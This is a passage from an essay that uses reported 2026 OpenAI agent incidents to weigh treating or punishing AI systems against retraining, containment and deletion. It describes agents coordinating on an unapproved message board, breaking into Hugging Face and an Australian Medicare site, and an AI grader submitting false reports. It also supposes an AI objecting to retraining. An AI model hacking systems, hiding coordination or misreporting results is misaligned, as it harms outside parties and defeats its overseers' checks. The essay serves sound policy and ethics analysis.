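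OpenAI had missed an earlier chance to contain the problem. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unapproved message board and cases of forbidden internet access. When the agents caused an outage in early July, the security team closed one known gap, rebuilt the affected service and let the tests resume. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or realize how significant the agents' communication was. By July 8, the agents were online and exchanging messages again.

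After a security alert on July 19, OpenAI began stopping the tests and quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. It notified Hugging Face and publicly disclosed its involvement on July 21. It later paused some training of other models while it improved its security.

The search for causes went well beyond the agents' final actions. The tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the incident, which suggests they turned to riskier methods when stuck. An earlier training run had also rewarded some forms of cheating, which OpenAI thinks may have contributed to the incident.

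OpenAI then found that using the instructions and controls from its public products, which had been missing, could make the models more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems during these tests. It also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion into Hugging Face. Punishing the model would not have fixed the impossible tasks or the missing monitoring. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for tests of its more capable models, and is training models to stop safely when a task is impossible.

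METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, also independently investigated the models' behavior. This is valuable because an outside group has less reason to choose the most flattering explanation.

OpenAI was slower to inform people in Australia. In June an agent was researching public spending on medicines when an Australian government website blocked its requests. The site publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent got around the blocks and reached files that were not public. In the transcript *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says the government did not believe the agent had accessed personal information, but he calls both the delay and the form of the notification unacceptable.

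Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government emails and text messages to reconstruct the delays in the response. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, almost eight weeks after it happened. The company did not notify the responsible agency until September 10, about four weeks later, when it emailed a mailbox for security tips from the public. Agency staff saw the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

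Better monitoring could have shortened the first eight weeks, but not the next four, because OpenAI already knew about the breach by then. The remedy for that later delay is a deadline for telling the people affected and a contact who will read the message promptly. The delay seems to have done little damage in this case, and Australia's deputy prime minister described the impact as "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). If the breach had deleted appointments, patients could have died as a result of twelve weeks of silence.

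OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the unauthorized access and for how it handled the response. It had already published a voluntary process for disclosing such cases in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the company's disclosure page covered 19 incidents by mid-October. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them months later.

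Two of these incidents also show how hard it can be to confirm that a treatment has worked. In one, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls to download hospital data, and the AI grader marked some of the agent's answers correct. In the other, an AI grader tried to submit false reports of its findings. If a vendor uses one AI system to judge whether another has improved, someone also needs to check those judgments.

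When disclosure is voluntary, a company can also choose not to disclose. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged one episode only after outside researchers had published a report on it. Its agents had been posting on a little-used German website, where the researchers found about 17,000 posts. Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026) reports that in November Australia announced plans for an AI safety regulator and a requirement that AI companies report hacks. Mandatory reporting seems a better basis for protecting outsiders, because they can't ask about a breach they have never heard of.

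### When does treatment end?

The most serious objection to the medical model is that it can give the people in charge more power over a wrongdoer than punishment does. The writer C. S. Lewis made this objection in *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment* (1949), which argues against the idea that the state should cure criminals instead of punishing them.

A judge who imposes a deserved sentence has to let the offender go once he has served it, but doctors release him when they think he is cured, which might take ten years for a minor theft. Lewis argued that anyone can dispute whether a sentence is deserved, since desert is a moral question, but that only other experts can dispute a claim about a cure. He also feared that a government could call any belief it disliked a disease, and suggested that it might start with Christianity. The doctors' kindness would make matters worse, because people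 who think they are helping have no reason to stop. Lewis thought that curing a man against his will classes him with "infants, imbeciles, and domestic animals".

In *Persons and Punishment* (1968), Herbert Morris imagines a society that regards every crime as a symptom of illness. He compares it with a fair system of punishment, in which everyone benefits from the rules and accepts the burden of obeying them. A thief enjoys the benefits without accepting the burden. Punishment takes away this unfair advantage, and he can then return as an equal who owes nothing more.

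The society that treats crime as illness sees a theft as something that happened to the thief, like a fever. He owes nothing for it, so he can never reach the point of having made up for it. Doctors might treat him before he has stolen anything, and they would have less reason to worry about treating the wrong person, since they regard treatment as a benefit. Morris concludes that people have a right to be punished, because they have a right to be treated as persons whose own choices help decide what happens to them.

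Caruso's rule of least restriction answers part of this. He would not lock up a petty thief for ten years if monitoring were enough. But the limit depends on danger. A man might murder his brother for an inheritance and have no reason to hurt anyone else. If doctors were certain that he was no longer dangerous, the quarantine model would give the state no reason to hold him. A retributivist can explain why this seems wrong, so Lewis and Morris have identified something that the model leaves out when it deals with people.

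Their argument about standing does not obviously apply to present AI systems. Morris was defending beings who can choose whether to obey shared rules and who benefit when others obey them. The hospital's agent gains nothing when people respect medical records. Treating a man like a domestic animal insults him because he is more than that. If the agent has no standing as a person, the vendor does not insult it in this way by correcting its faults.

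Lewis's question of who decides what counts as a disease matters even if AI systems have no moral status. During the Hugging Face incident, some agents refused to take part because they judged the hacking unethical. A company that cared only about finished tasks could treat such refusals as a fault and train its models not to refuse. Similarly, a vendor might train an agent to stop telling hospitals about skipped tests. Such treatment would harm the public, so outsiders should be able to see what behavior a company is trying to remove and why.

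Treatment has no natural end, which is also a practical problem. A hospital that restricts an agent could set a date when the restriction ends unless someone produces new evidence of danger. It could also state in advance what would count as a cure, such as 3,000 suitable tests without a failure. Treatment would then have something like the fixed end of a prison sentence, though the date should depend on the danger rather than the size of the original harm.

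### Systems whose moral status is uncertain

People who are unsure whether a dangerous AI system has interests of its own could still contain it rather than leave it running, because quarantine is sometimes justified even for someone who is certainly a person. Punishment, even if deserved, would not be a safe substitute for containment, since the system might be as dangerous at the end of its sentence as at the beginning.

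Retraining is harder to justify than containment. In England, magistrates can order an infectious person to stay in isolation but cannot order them to accept treatment. Retraining resembles treatment without consent, and it can change what the system wants as well as what it does. If a system objected to retraining beforehand and approved of it afterward, the approval would be poor evidence that the retraining was right, because the retraining could have produced it.

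Deletion is the most drastic option. Caruso says his model would not justify the death penalty. By the same reasoning, it would rarely justify deleting a system that mattered morally, because storing the system's weights offline would normally contain the danger just as well. Saving a copy before retraining would preserve the original in case the change was a mistake. Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of its public models is a precaution of this kind.

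Storage is also risky, because someone could steal the weights and run the system again. If a model could help kill a great many people and nobody could keep its weights secure, deleting it might be the least restrictive measure that worked. The case for deletion would then be based on self-defense, not on what the system deserved.

### Could inquiries without blame protect reckless companies?

A company could also use the language of safety to avoid responsibility. Its managers might describe a decision to ignore warnings as a "system failure", promise to learn from it and keep the details confidential. Patients would get a better agent, but the people who had knowingly risked patients' health would still keep their bonuses.

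Supporters of a just culture can reply that it was never meant to exempt recklessness from punishment. American aviation's reporting system doesn't protect pilots who deliberately break the rules, and the police and regulators can hold inquiries separate from NHS England's safety investigations. American law also protects investigators' work by barring the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages. This doesn't give airlines immunity, because lawyers can still gather facts about the accident in other ways.

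This is a good reply if someone independent decides which conduct was reckless. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, argues in *Just Culture* (2007) that who draws the line matters more than where it is. A vendor that draws its own line has an obvious reason to classify reckless conduct as a risky habit. It could also protect its senior managers by calling a junior engineer's slip reckless.

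In OpenAI's case, an independent investigator would ask who saw the warnings in late May and why the warnings did not reach the people handling the outage in July. If those leaders really didn't know how serious the signs were, that counts against calling them reckless, though the company may still be culpable for keeping its teams poorly informed. The investigator would also ask why OpenAI took about four weeks to tell Australia about a breach it had already recorded. The delay might have come from an oversight, a bad procedure or a deliberate choice, and the company's apology does not show which.

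Australia has kept the technical repair of its Medicare website separate from the question of whether anyone broke the law, so the repair did not have to wait for an answer. The agency that runs the website investigated the weakness and worked to fix it. The government set up a taskforce to review the incident, and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the federal police.

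Aviation's reporting rules also need changes to suit AI companies. They protect individual pilots, who might otherwise hide a mistake for fear of losing their licenses. A large company has lawyers, controls most of the evidence and can profit from the risks it takes, so it has a much weaker claim to the same protection. A regulator could require companies to report serious incidents while keeping employees' names confidential. An engineer who admits skipping a test would then be safe from dismissal for an honest mistake, but her report would not protect a manager who had ordered her to skip it.
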